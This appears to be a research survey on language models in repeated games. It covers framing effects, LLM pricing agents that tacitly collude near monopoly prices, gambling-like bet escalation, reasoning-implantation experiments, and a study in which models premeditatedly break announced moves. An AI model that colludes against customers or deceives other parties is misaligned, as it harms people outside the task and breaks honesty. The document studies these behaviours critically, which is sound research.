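The story around a game can change what is at stake, so a model that cooperates in one story and defects in another may not be inconsistent. If only the points matter, it is inconsistent, and its cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is a mistake. But an arms race also endangers civilians, whose interests aren't in the payoff table. Friends have obligations to each other that rival firms don't, and players in a sports match are supposed to try to beat each other. People respond to such cues too. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment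 in which calling a game a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour changed how people played it.

In Lorè and Heydari's games, GPT-4's steady cooperation under the story about friends looks more like a rule against taking advantage of a friend than like greater trust or equal concern for both players' scores. Trust alone wouldn't explain it, because defecting in the prisoner's dilemma earns more whatever the friend does, and a snowdrift player who expects cooperation has more reason to defect. Equal concern for both scores doesn't explain it well either. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation yields 5 + 5 = 10 points, while defecting against a cooperating friend yields 10 + 2 = 12, so a player who valued both scores equally would defect if it thought the friend more than 75% likely to cooperate.

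The models' written reasoning in the newer scenarios is consistent with these results. Cobben and colleagues classified the reasoning of four models. Appeals to total welfare were 21 points more common where the pair reached the best joint outcome, while reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 points less common. This fits the idea that a story changes which considerations affect a model's choice, although the reasoning could also be a justification for a choice the model would have made anyway.

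There is also clear evidence of inconsistency. In Robinson and Burden's study, swapping the labels A and B, which doesn't affect the stakes, changed 15% of Llama's and Claude's choices and 21% of GPT-4o's, though some of this may be ordinary variation between repeated answers. It is also hard to think of a norm that would make ancient allies trustworthy in the real world but not in an imaginary one.

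Several controls would help to separate the two explanations:

- Give every story the same goal, and state that the points already include any effect on the relationship and on other people. If the stories still change the choices, different stakes are a poor explanation.
- Ask the model in a separate prompt to rank the four outcomes. If the ranking changes with the story and the choices follow it, the model is at least consistent within each story.
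- Raise the reward for defecting in small steps. A player who values loyalty to a friend at, say, 6 points should switch once, when defecting earns 6 points more than cooperating.
- Change details that have no bearing on the stakes, such as the players' names. This shows how much a model's choices vary for no good reason.

The answer also affects whether regret is a meaningful measure in such a game, because regret calculated from points measures a player's loss only if the player is supposed to care only about points.

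### Two instructions for setting prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, changed the instruction and kept the game the same. Their paper, which they revised in August 2026, describes a market with two sellers. Each is a separate copy of GPT-4 that sets a price in each of 300 rounds. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

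units and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁, because each unit costs 1. The final 1 in the formula stands for customers who buy from neither seller. A lower price attracts customers from the other seller and from this group.

The models aren't given the formula. They receive both sellers' prices and their own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with notes they wrote for themselves in the previous round. They can communicate only through prices.

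Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differ only in a few lines. Both make long-run profit the top priority and encourage the model to explore many strategies. The "profit prompt" then repeats that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" instead allows risky or aggressive experiments and mentions that pricing below the competitor usually sells more of the product. Neither prompt suggests cooperating with the other seller.

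The benchmarks are the competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose. Profits are per seller per round, and the models' results are averages over the last 50 rounds.

| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
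| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

With the profit prompt, GPT-4 set substantially higher prices than with the undercutting prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and its profits were close to the monopoly level. Each prompt had 21 runs.

The undercutting prompt says that lower prices usually sell more, and the profit prompt doesn't, so the prompts might have differed in the information they gave the model as well as in wording. Fish and colleagues therefore asked fresh copies of the model whether a lower price usually sells more. With either prompt, the answer was yes in all 20 trials. Since the model gave this answer even without the extra line, the line apparently changed which considerations influenced its choices. The models' written plans support this, because concern about price wars appeared more often with the profit prompt.

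When one seller had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, the first charged more but the second earned more. So although the profit prompt is best for a pair of sellers, it is not the best one for a seller whose competitor uses it.

Another version of the undercutting prompt added that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, sellers who care less about the future have more reason to undercut now, but the average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685. However, the prompt didn't specify how strong the preference was, and a seller with only a slight preference for early profit would have little reason to change its prices.

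A few words in the prompt also affected how much bidders earned in auctions. Two bidders who valued an item equally competed in repeated auctions, where the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. In the equilibrium of a single auction, both bid the full value and earn nothing. Some prompts included a reminder that lower bids lead to higher profits when they win, and others a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Average profit was 11.5% of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6% with the second.

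A February 2026 repeat of the pricing experiment used GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Fish and colleagues describe the results as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The average price was 71% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and the average profit was 43% of the way. If both sellers had charged the average price of 1.79 in every round, each would have earned more, about 32.5, so prices must have varied a good deal. The repeat used only the profit prompt, so it is unknown whether the two prompts still lead to different prices on a current model.

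### High profit with high regret

Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and each earns 33.8 per round. If one cut its price to 1.66 for a single round, it would earn 41.2 and the other would earn 20.1. Each seller therefore has a regret of about 7.4 for every round in which neither cuts its price, which adds up to an external regret of more than 2,200 over 300 rounds. Two sellers who always charge the competitive price have no regret, but each earns about 3,400 less over 300 rounds.

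As in the prisoner's dilemma, external regret does not account for how the other seller would react. Suppose one seller permanently cuts its price to 1.66 and the other responds with its own best price, about 1.55. The seller that cut first earns only 23.7 per round, so keeping its price high was the better choice as measured by policy regret.

If both sellers keep external regret low, they can't stay at the monopoly price. That would benefit their customers, so whether low regret is desirable in a market depends on whose interests count.

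### Markets with different models

High regret doesn't always come with high profit. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the pricing game to four sellers and used a shorter version of the profit prompt. The sellers were cheap models from four companies with little or no reasoning, and Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The main measure is a collusion index:

Index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

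It is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. With four sellers, these levels correspond to prices of 1.33 and 2.05.

| The four sellers | Index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
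| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

GPT-5 Nano's index was negative because in most runs its prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, not because it competed hard.

Gemini made a different mistake in 4 of its 20 runs. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in these runs all four sellers stayed there and described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Each earned about 0.03 per round in Lee's units, less than half the competitive profit. A seller that dropped to 1.79 would have earned 0.54. At the monopoly price, each seller earns 0.20 and could earn 0.34 by cutting to 1.50. Regret is high in both cases, but the sellers gain from leaving prices alone only at the monopoly price. A researcher needs to know the profits as well as the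 regret to tell these cases apart.

Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Gemini sets the highest opening prices, and markets with two Gemini sellers and two from Claude or DeepSeek settled at high profits. Gemini profited less than the other model in these markets, though. In markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, and the profit index was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in only 22% of the rounds that followed a new undercut, so DeepSeek could keep its advantage. A model that didn't respond to a rival's undercutting would also have regret, but in this case the rival gets the profit.

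Two GPT-5 Nano sellers were enough to stop most markets from settling. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT-5 Nano settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it. The evidence that particular mixtures raise or lower profits is weaker, because most of these effects were not statistically significant after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Fairness or a plan for later rounds

Models often justify such restraint by appealing to fairness. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) examines this reasoning in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of its games, two firms choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and firm 1 earns x₁ × (15 − x₁ − x₂). In equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25. If each produced 3.75, both would earn 28.1, but either could then earn 31.6 in a single round by raising its output to 5.625.

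The goal in the prompt made a large difference in these games. When the goal was to maximise profit in the current round only, the models chose best replies and play moved to the equilibrium. When the goal was to maximise total profit over all rounds, they changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. When the prompt did not specify how many rounds counted, play became unstable.

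In one run of the quantity game, both firms began by producing 5. Firm 1 cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, firm 2 followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe this with a formula in which the value of an outcome to a model is its own payoff, plus the other's payoff times a weight, minus a penalty for unequal quantities. The formula is very flexible because it has two weights to estimate and each round provides only one observed quantity.

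The end of the game is more informative. In the second-to-last round, a firm raised its quantity to 4.5, and in the last round it played its exact best reply. If the model valued the other firm's payoff for its own sake, it would have no reason to stop holding back in the last round. Its earlier restraint looks more like a way to protect future profits.

Some of the cooperation also resulted directly from the instructions. In a bidding game with a similar conflict of interest, Gemini was told that both sides gain by bidding low, given low-bid cooperation as its goal, and advised to punish an opponent who takes advantage. Its success with this prompt shows that it can carry out a cooperative plan, but not that it would choose one unprompted. In games with more players, cooperation broke down when the model saw only the total of everyone's actions. The total is enough to calculate one's own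 payoff, but not to identify which player is being unfair.

### Goals and free bets in a losing game

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) used a game without an opponent in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* Six models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, started with $100 at a slot machine that pays three times the bet with probability 0.3. A $1 bet returns 90 cents on average, so the best choice is not to play, and expected regret is 10% of the total amount bet. The researchers use "addiction-like" only to describe betting patterns and do not claim that models feel cravings.

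Every bet was $10 in half of the games, while in the other half the model could choose any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100. Depending on the model, bankruptcy rates were 0% to 3.1% with fixed bets and 5% to 72% when the model chose the amount. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0.4% and 72.3%.

Lee and colleagues also measured *loss chasing*, a gambler's habit of betting more to win back a loss. If r is the bet divided by the current balance, then

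Loss chasing = the average, over losing rounds, of max(0, (next r − r) ÷ r)

After a single loss, r rose by 58% when the bet size was free and by 10% when it was fixed. The measure exaggerates loss chasing because the balance shrinks after a loss. A player who loses $10 of $100 and bets $10 again raises r by 11% without raising the bet, and one who loses $50 of $100 and bets $50 again doubles r. The measure also counts falls in r as zero, so a player who varied its bets at random would seem to chase losses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that balance affects the measure and interpret it as exposure to risk after a loss.

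Free betting gives a model more choice but also lets it bet more. To separate these effects, three models were tested with the same maximum bet in both conditions, from $10 to $70. Fixed bets were always the maximum, while free bets could be smaller. The models still went bankrupt more often with free bets at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average. With free bets and a $70 maximum, GPT-4o mini bet only $15 to $20 on average but played 17 to 20 rounds, which implies total bets of roughly $250 to $400 and an expected loss of $25 to $40.

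A further test on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the freedom to change the bet matters most. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the program set a $70 bet, 5% when the model chose its bet once, and 85% when it could choose again each round. Lee and colleagues conclude that loss chasing happens when the model can keep changing its bet. But the rules may explain part of the increase. After losing $70 of $100, a player with a fixed bet can't afford another, while one who can change its bet can keep playing with the remaining $30. In a similar comparison, Llama placed a bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-bet games.

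A second task tested the effect of a stated goal. The model could either leave or choose among three losing gambles with different levels of risk. Asking it to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36% and increased the share of choices that went to the riskiest gamble. Simply telling the model to maximise the reward had no such effect on bankruptcy.

Taking more risk can be sensible for a player with a target. At the slot machine, someone who wants to turn $100 into $200 and bets $10 at a time succeeds about 25% of the time. Betting just enough to reach the target in one win, or the whole balance if even that would fall short, raises the chance to about 45%. The larger bets also reduce the expected loss from nearly $50 to about $11, because the player bets less money in total. Bankruptcy is therefore a poor measure of regret, and a target, like a cover story, can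 change which choice is best.

Having a target does not justify raising it, however. With the goal prompt, models raised their targets during play in nearly half of the games, compared with 11% to 17% without it. For explicitly stated targets alone, the rate rose from about zero without the prompt to between 25% and 37% with it. A player that raises its target no longer has a reason to stop, and every further bet adds to its expected regret.

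An instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed bets in every model that showed a gap. All six models are small or date from 2024 and 2025, and the experiment did not test the larger reasoning models of 2026.

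## Replaying and editing single rounds

When two prompts lead to different results over a whole run, the wording may have caused some of the differences only indirectly. Two sellers with different instructions choose different prices in round 1, so by round 10 they also have different records to read. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the record, an experimenter can stop at round 10, keep the record fixed and change only the instruction.

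A language model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so sending the saved prompt again puts it back in exactly the same position. The experimenter can sample the same round a hundred times, then change one number or sentence in the prompt and sample it a hundred times more. This is impossible with people, who would remember the first attempt.

A round can be replayed only if the program saved the model's full input, including any notes the model generated earlier, and the model version and settings have not changed. At a temperature above 0, repeating the request reproduces the probabilities of the possible replies, but not necessarily the original reply.

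### The same histories for every player

The simplest use of replay is to give several players the same record and compare their next choices. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did this on their hard five-button task, with GPT-3.5 as the language model. They generated 50 histories of 30 rounds each by pressing buttons at random, 50 with UCB and 50 with Thompson sampling. They recorded how often each player chose the button with the best average so far (the greedy choice) and how often it chose the least-tried button.

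| Player | Greedy: random histories | Greedy: UCB's | Greedy: Thompson's | Least-tried: random histories | Least-tried: UCB's | Least-tried: Thompson's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 84% | 66% | 55% | 46% | 9% | 26% |
| Thompson sampling | 60% | 54% | 53% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5, basic prompt | 34% | 36% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5, with reasoning | 50% | 84% | 58% | 12% | 0% | 4% |
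| GPT-3.5, table of averages | 82% | 94% | 84% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, hint | 20% | 18% | 22% | 60% | 38% | 38% |

UCB follows the same rule in every column, yet it chose the least-tried button in 46% of the random histories and only 9% of its own. In a random history, a button may have few presses by chance. A button with 1 reward in 3 presses scores 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91, so UCB picks it over one with 3 rewards in 7 presses (0.43 + 0.38 = 0.81). In UCB's own histories, a button usually has few presses because it rarely gave a reward. A button with no rewards in 2 presses scores 0.71, so UCB instead picks one with 6 rewards in 10 presses, which scores 0.92.

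Readers therefore can't tell from a rate of 9% or 46% whether a player explores enough unless the experimenter also reports who produced the history. Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged the prompt with the table of averages too greedy and the prompt with the hint too close to uniform play. They considered the other two GPT-3.5 prompts within the algorithms' range, although both failed in full runs. That judgement seems generous to the basic prompt, whose greedy rate on random histories was 34%, compared with 60% and 84% for the algorithms.

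None of the histories came from GPT-3.5 itself. A model might choose sensibly after 30 rounds of UCB's play but never produce such a record on its own. Histories saved from the model's own runs would be more relevant to suffix failures, especially histories that end just after it stops pressing the best button. A fixed-history test can show how a player responds to a particular kind of record, but not how often the player would produce one.

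### One controlled payoff

In an ordinary run, a low payoff follows a choice the model made, so it is hard to tell whether the model leaves an option because of the payoff or because it never favoured that option. Austin and colleagues removed this problem by writing the first round themselves, so that the model appeared to have chosen the option with the most attractive name and received a payoff r. They varied r from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, asked for the next choice 20 times in each configuration, and compared how often the model switched.

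Qwen3 and OLMo's switching jumped when the payoff r was below zero in all three stories, but Gemini's did so only when it recommended garments with meaningful names. The size of the payoff had no clear effect on switching, which rose and fell irregularly as r increased, with weak and inconsistent signs of another threshold around 1.

Much of that irregularity could be chance. If the true switching rate is 50%, the rate measured from 20 replies has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the rates at neighbouring values of r can easily differ by 20 points. The effect of the payoff's sign is much better supported, because 400 replies per configuration follow a negative payoff and 400 follow a positive one.

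The sweep shows that the payoff itself affects the next choice. It doesn't show whether the threshold is 0 because models expect positive rewards or because they value untried options at 0. Another edit could distinguish between these explanations. If the prompt listed each untried option with an average of 1, a model that only compares the listed averages should start switching at 1 instead of 0.

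### Inserting a plan

Fish and colleagues developed *implantation* to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions. The experimenter resets a run to one round, replaces the model's reasoning text there and observes how the action changes.

Their sellers kept two files, one for plans and one for insights, and read both before setting the next price. The 42 main runs with GPT-4 produced 88,419 sentences of plans, of which 239 mentioned a price war. A measure of similarity in meaning classed 221 of these as wanting to avoid one. The experiment then had four steps:

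1. Choose three sentences that clearly express this wish, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops.
2. Restore each seller to its position just before each of rounds 2 to 13.
3. Replace its plans with one of the sentences, and erase its insights in case they contradict it.
4. Sample a new price and compare it with the price in the original run.

This gave 3,024 new prices across 42 runs, two sellers, 12 rounds and three sentences. Fish and colleagues repeated the procedure with four sentences that recommend undercutting the competitor, which gave another 4,032. The table shows the average change in price. For scale, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

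| Inserted plan | Sellers with the profit prompt | Sellers with the undercutting prompt | All sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |
| Difference between the two | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

Each edit inserts a sentence and also deletes everything the seller had written. Fish and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions. The last row of the table shows the difference between the two edits, which is similar for the two prompts. Both edits delete the same notes in the same rounds, so this difference comes from the inserted sentences alone.

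Deleting the sellers' notes also seems to affect prices. If the two kinds of sentence have equal and opposite effects, the deletion lowered prices by about 0.015 for sellers with the profit prompt and raised them by about the same amount for the others. This fits Fish and colleagues' view that the profit prompt already leads to plans that avoid price wars. Deleting both files and inserting a neutral sentence would test the effect of the deletion directly.

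#### From a possible cause to the actual one

Implantation shows that a plan to avoid price wars can raise prices, but it is weaker evidence that such plans kept prices high in the original runs. Fewer than 1% of the sellers' 25,200 plans can have mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues suggest that concern about price wars is usually present even when the text doesn't mention it, but this is difficult to test by editing text.

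Another result from Fish and colleagues counts against a simple link between concern about price wars and prices. Adding a preference for earlier profit to the undercutting prompt barely changed prices, but it made plans 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars. Plans then expressed this concern at least as often as with the profit prompt. They speculate that thinking about the future offset the instruction to care less about it.

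The inserted plans were also unusual because GPT-4 had written each sentence in a different run, usually as one item in a longer plan. A single strong warning may affect the price more on its own than among other points. It may also make no sense given the earlier prices, in which case the reply shows how the model handles odd notes. A more natural test would restore the previous round, sample the model's own plan many times, and run the same next round with each version. Every plan would then be one the model could have written in that position.

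Fish and colleagues ran implantation only on GPT-4, so whether inserted plans would move a current model's prices is unknown.

### Cutting and deleting reasoning

A model's explanation is *unfaithful* if it doesn't describe what led to the answer. Implantation can't rule out unfaithful reasoning in the current round, because it edits notes that the model reads before reasoning. The model could follow the edited notes as it would any other instruction in the prompt, and still write explanations that have little to do with its choice.

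Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, edited a model's reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each game lasted 30 rounds against an opponent with a fixed strategy.

Their first edit cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks the model for its move. The answer usually settled close to the end, at a median of 98% of the way through the text. It should have settled early if the reasoning only justified a decision made at the start. In one example, the opponent had cooperated in every round, and the model initially leaned towards cooperating. The probability of defecting rose sharply only after the reasoning had established that the opponent always cooperates.

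Das and Dube also tested which sentences mattered, since a late decision doesn't show this. They deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much each deletion changed the model's predictions of the words in later sentences. In the same example, deleting the observation that the opponent had consistently cooperated changed those predictions.

Deletion can understate a sentence's importance because later sentences stay in place and often repeat the same point. Deletion also measures the effect on later wording, which may differ from the effect on the move. To measure the effect on the move, an experimenter could delete the sentence and everything after it, then have the model continue many times. Even so, the late settling is good evidence that this model's reasoning affects its move. The result covers one fairly small model, and larger models may rely less on their written reasoning.

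### Inferring a strategy from play

Some questions about strategy don't require any editing, because the answer may already be in the saved moves. Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price pₜ depends on its own previous price and its rival's previous price rₜ₋₁:

pₜ = a + γpₜ₋₁ + δrₜ₋₁ + error

They used rounds 101 to 300 and gave each seller in each run its own constant a. A positive δ means a seller tends to charge less after its rival has charged less, and a positive γ means price changes persist.

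| | γ, own last price | δ, rival's last price |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers have the profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| Both sellers have the undercutting prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |

With the profit prompt, when a rival cuts its price by 0.10, the model's price is about 0.010 lower in the next round, and about half of that reduction remains in the round after. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme that is steeper with the profit prompt. With the undercutting prompt, δ is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

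These responses seem too small to deter undercutting. If a rival cuts its price permanently, the formula implies that the seller eventually lowers its own price by δ/(1 − γ), or about 20%, of the cut. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and each earns 33.8 per round. If one permanently drops its price to 1.66, the other would settle at about 1.87, and the first would still earn about 39 per round. The high prices must then depend on something else, such as sellers expecting a harsher response than they would get. A large cut might also provoke more retaliation than the formula predicts, since the formula mainly reflects the smaller changes in the data.

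The coefficients are correlations, and two copies of the same model may lower their prices together because they receive similar records. Replaying a round would test more directly whether a seller responds to its rival's price. The experimenter could restore the round, lower the rival's last price from 1.92 to 1.66, adjust the sales and profit figures to match, and compare the seller's next price with and without the edit.

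#### Matching moves to known rules

In games with two actions, researchers can compare a player's moves with those of simple rules. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever. The table shows what these rules do against the same opponent.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
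|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |

All four rules give the same moves for the first three rounds. Tit-for-tat first differs from win-stay, lose-shift in round 5, and a second defection is needed to distinguish win-stay, lose-shift from grim trigger. If the opponent never defects, all four rules give the same moves however many rounds are played.

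*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) measures tit-for-tat as the share of rounds, after the first, in which the player copied the opponent's previous move. It measures retaliation as the share of the opponent's "steal" moves that the player answered with "steal" in the next round. A player who always steals gets a perfect retaliation score without reacting to the opponent, so this score needs to be read alongside the player's moves after the opponent has split.

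A more formal method estimates how common each rule is in a group of players. Suppose a player following a rule makes the prescribed move with probability β. If m of its n moves match the rule, then

Likelihood of the moves under the rule = βᵐ(1 − β)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

With β = 0.95, a rule that fits all ten moves is 361 times as likely to produce them as a rule that fits eight. The method then finds the mixture of rules that makes everyone's moves most likely. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies it to people who played the prisoner's dilemma against an AI. When people could communicate throughout the game instead of only beforehand, the estimated share using grim trigger fell by 43 percentage points, and always cooperating became the most common rule, at 40%. If communication also made defections rarer, though, these two rules would be harder to tell apart.

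Han and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. They generated 10,000 artificial ten-round records, some with 5% random errors, and the best classifier identified the rule correctly 98.4% of the time. They then applied it, together with exact matching, to 1,800 games between copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large. They kept the 81% of players' records where the classification confidence was at least 0.9.

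The accuracy figure probably doesn't carry over to games between two language models. The artificial players faced a random opponent, whose early defections tested every rule, while two language models may cooperate for all ten rounds. About a quarter of the records that Han and colleagues kept fit more than one rule. They count such a record once for each matching rule, so ten rounds of mutual cooperation can add to the share of tit-for-tat players even though there was no defection to retaliate against. Their finding that nearly half of the players used tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift is therefore uncertain. A separate analysis found that about 20% of players changed rules during the game, which a single label can't represent.

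Editing a round can settle many of these ambiguous cases. If the experimenter restores a game in which both players have cooperated and changes the opponent's last move to a defection, a player who always cooperates should still cooperate, while one playing tit-for-tat should defect.

### Plans, announcements and actions

None of these strategy labels shows whether a player intended to keep its word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, record intentions by dividing each round into three stages. Each of five players first writes a private plan, then announces a move to the others, and finally chooses its actual move. Announcements aren't binding. The comparison is between the three moves named by the same player in the same round:

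| Announcement matches plan | Action matches announcement | Shi and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fully honest |
| No | Yes | Intended deceptive |
| Yes | No | Impulsive deviation |
| No | No | Premeditated deception |

The *premeditation rate* is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the private plan. In games with more than two moves, a final move can match neither the plan nor the announcement. Shi and colleagues say they don't count such cases as premeditated, but their formula includes them.

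GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six games of ten rounds each, with 20 runs per condition. Each model's honesty depended heavily on the game. Claude always did what it had announced in one game but broke 62% of its announcements in another. Where broken announcements were most common, more than 90% were premeditated. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where one player has to volunteer and is worse off for it, since only 4.5% of its broken announcements there were premeditated.

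A player can break an announcement without exploiting anyone. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each earns 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but switching to the expensive meal earns a diner 3.8 more, whatever the others do. Groups of GPT-5.2 players mostly announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, which earned them 2 points each with no external regret. Groups of Llama players announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. They broke their announcements about as often as the GPT-5.2 groups but earned 2.99 points each, with an external regret of nearly 3.8 per round.

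The protocol can show that a model wrote down a deviation before announcing its move, but not that it would have deviated without being asked for a plan. The planning prompt asks separately what the player will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two can differ. The final prompt includes the private plan, so a model that keeps to the plan may be following the text in its prompt, much as GPT-4 followed implanted plans. Shi and colleagues call the result self-reported premeditation because the plan may not reflect the process that produces the action. Replaying the final stage with the plan deleted or replaced by an honest one would show how much the plan affects the action.

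### How many replies are needed

The required sample size depends mainly on the size of the effect. Suppose a model chooses an option half the time and an edit changes that by 10 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level requires about 390 independent replies to each version. For a change of 30 points, about 44 are enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' test used 50 histories from each source, which is large enough to detect a difference like 46% against 9%, but not 30% against 24%.

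It also matters how the replies are spread. If an experimenter uses H independent histories, with m pairs of edited and unedited replies for each, then

Variance of the average effect = σ²(between histories)/H + σ²(between replies)/(H × m)

Sampling more replies to the same history reduces the error from variation between replies, but not the error from variation between histories. Suppose the true effect varies between histories with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the difference between one edited and one unedited reply varies within a history with a standard deviation of 70. With 1,000 pairs from ten histories, the standard error is about 6.7 points. With one pair from each of 1,000 histories, it is about 2.3. At temperature 0, repeating a request should add no information, so only new histories help.

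Rounds from the same run are not independent. Fish and colleagues' 3,024 prices come from 1,008 restored positions in 42 runs, and neighbouring rounds share most of their history. Their statistical test treats the prices as independent observations, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. Still, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because it reverses when the meaning of the sentence is reversed.

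Editing single rounds still takes relatively few calls. Those 3,024 requests are about as many as five complete runs with two sellers use. Following an effect over time takes more, because the experimenter has to run both the edited and the unedited version to the end, many times each. A price rise of 0.04 in one round may disappear in the next, or the rival may match it and both sellers may keep the higher price.

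## Separating mistaken beliefs from poor choices

Replaying a round can show what changes a model's action, but not why the action was bad. Suppose a model has to decide whether to shut down a machine that may be faulty. The loss is 100 for a needless shutdown, 500 for leaving a faulty machine on, and zero for a correct decision. If p is the probability of a fault, the expected loss is 100(1 − p) for shutting down and 500p for leaving the machine on, so shutting down is better when p is above 1/6.

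Suppose the evidence in the prompt implies a probability of 0.3. Shutting down then costs 70 on average and leaving the machine on costs 150, so a model that leaves it on has a regret of 80. The model may have misread the evidence and believed the probability was 0.1, which would make leaving the machine on a sensible choice. Or it may have correctly believed 0.3 and left the machine on anyway, with the same regret. A clearer record of past faults might help in the first case but not in the second.

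### Splitting the regret of one decision

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two causes by asking a model for its probability in one conversation and for its action in another. Write L(a, p) for the expected loss of action a when the probability is p. Let p* be the true probability, a the model's action, a* the best action given p*, and b the best action given the probability that the model stated. Then

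Total regret = L(a, p*) − L(a*, p*)

Belief part = L(b, p*) − L(a*, p*)

Choice part = L(a, p*) − L(b, p*)

The term L(b, p*) cancels when the two parts are added, so they sum to the total. These are some possible results for the machine when the true probability is 0.3:

| Stated probability | Action | Belief part | Choice part | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Leave on | 80 | 0 | 80 |
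| 0.3 | Leave on | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.1 | Shut down | 80 | −80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice part is negative when a model chooses better than it would have by following its stated belief, perhaps because it used a different belief when it chose. If the correct probability is 0.3, a stated probability of 0.9 is badly wrong but adds no regret, because both are above the decision threshold of 1/6 and lead to the same choice.

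In the experiment, the model reads a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. It then either estimates the probability of the outcome for a new case or makes a decision about that case under stated costs. Sun and colleagues used nine pairs of costs, which set the threshold for acting at values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They divided each regret by the largest loss that the costs allow, so a loss of 80 in the machine example would count as 80/500 = 0.16.

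When GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason first, they had no regret with zero or one feature. The table shows average regret with five features. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Reasoning | Total | Belief part | Choice part | Belief part, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
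| GPT-5.4 Mini | none | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | medium | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | minimal | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | high | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
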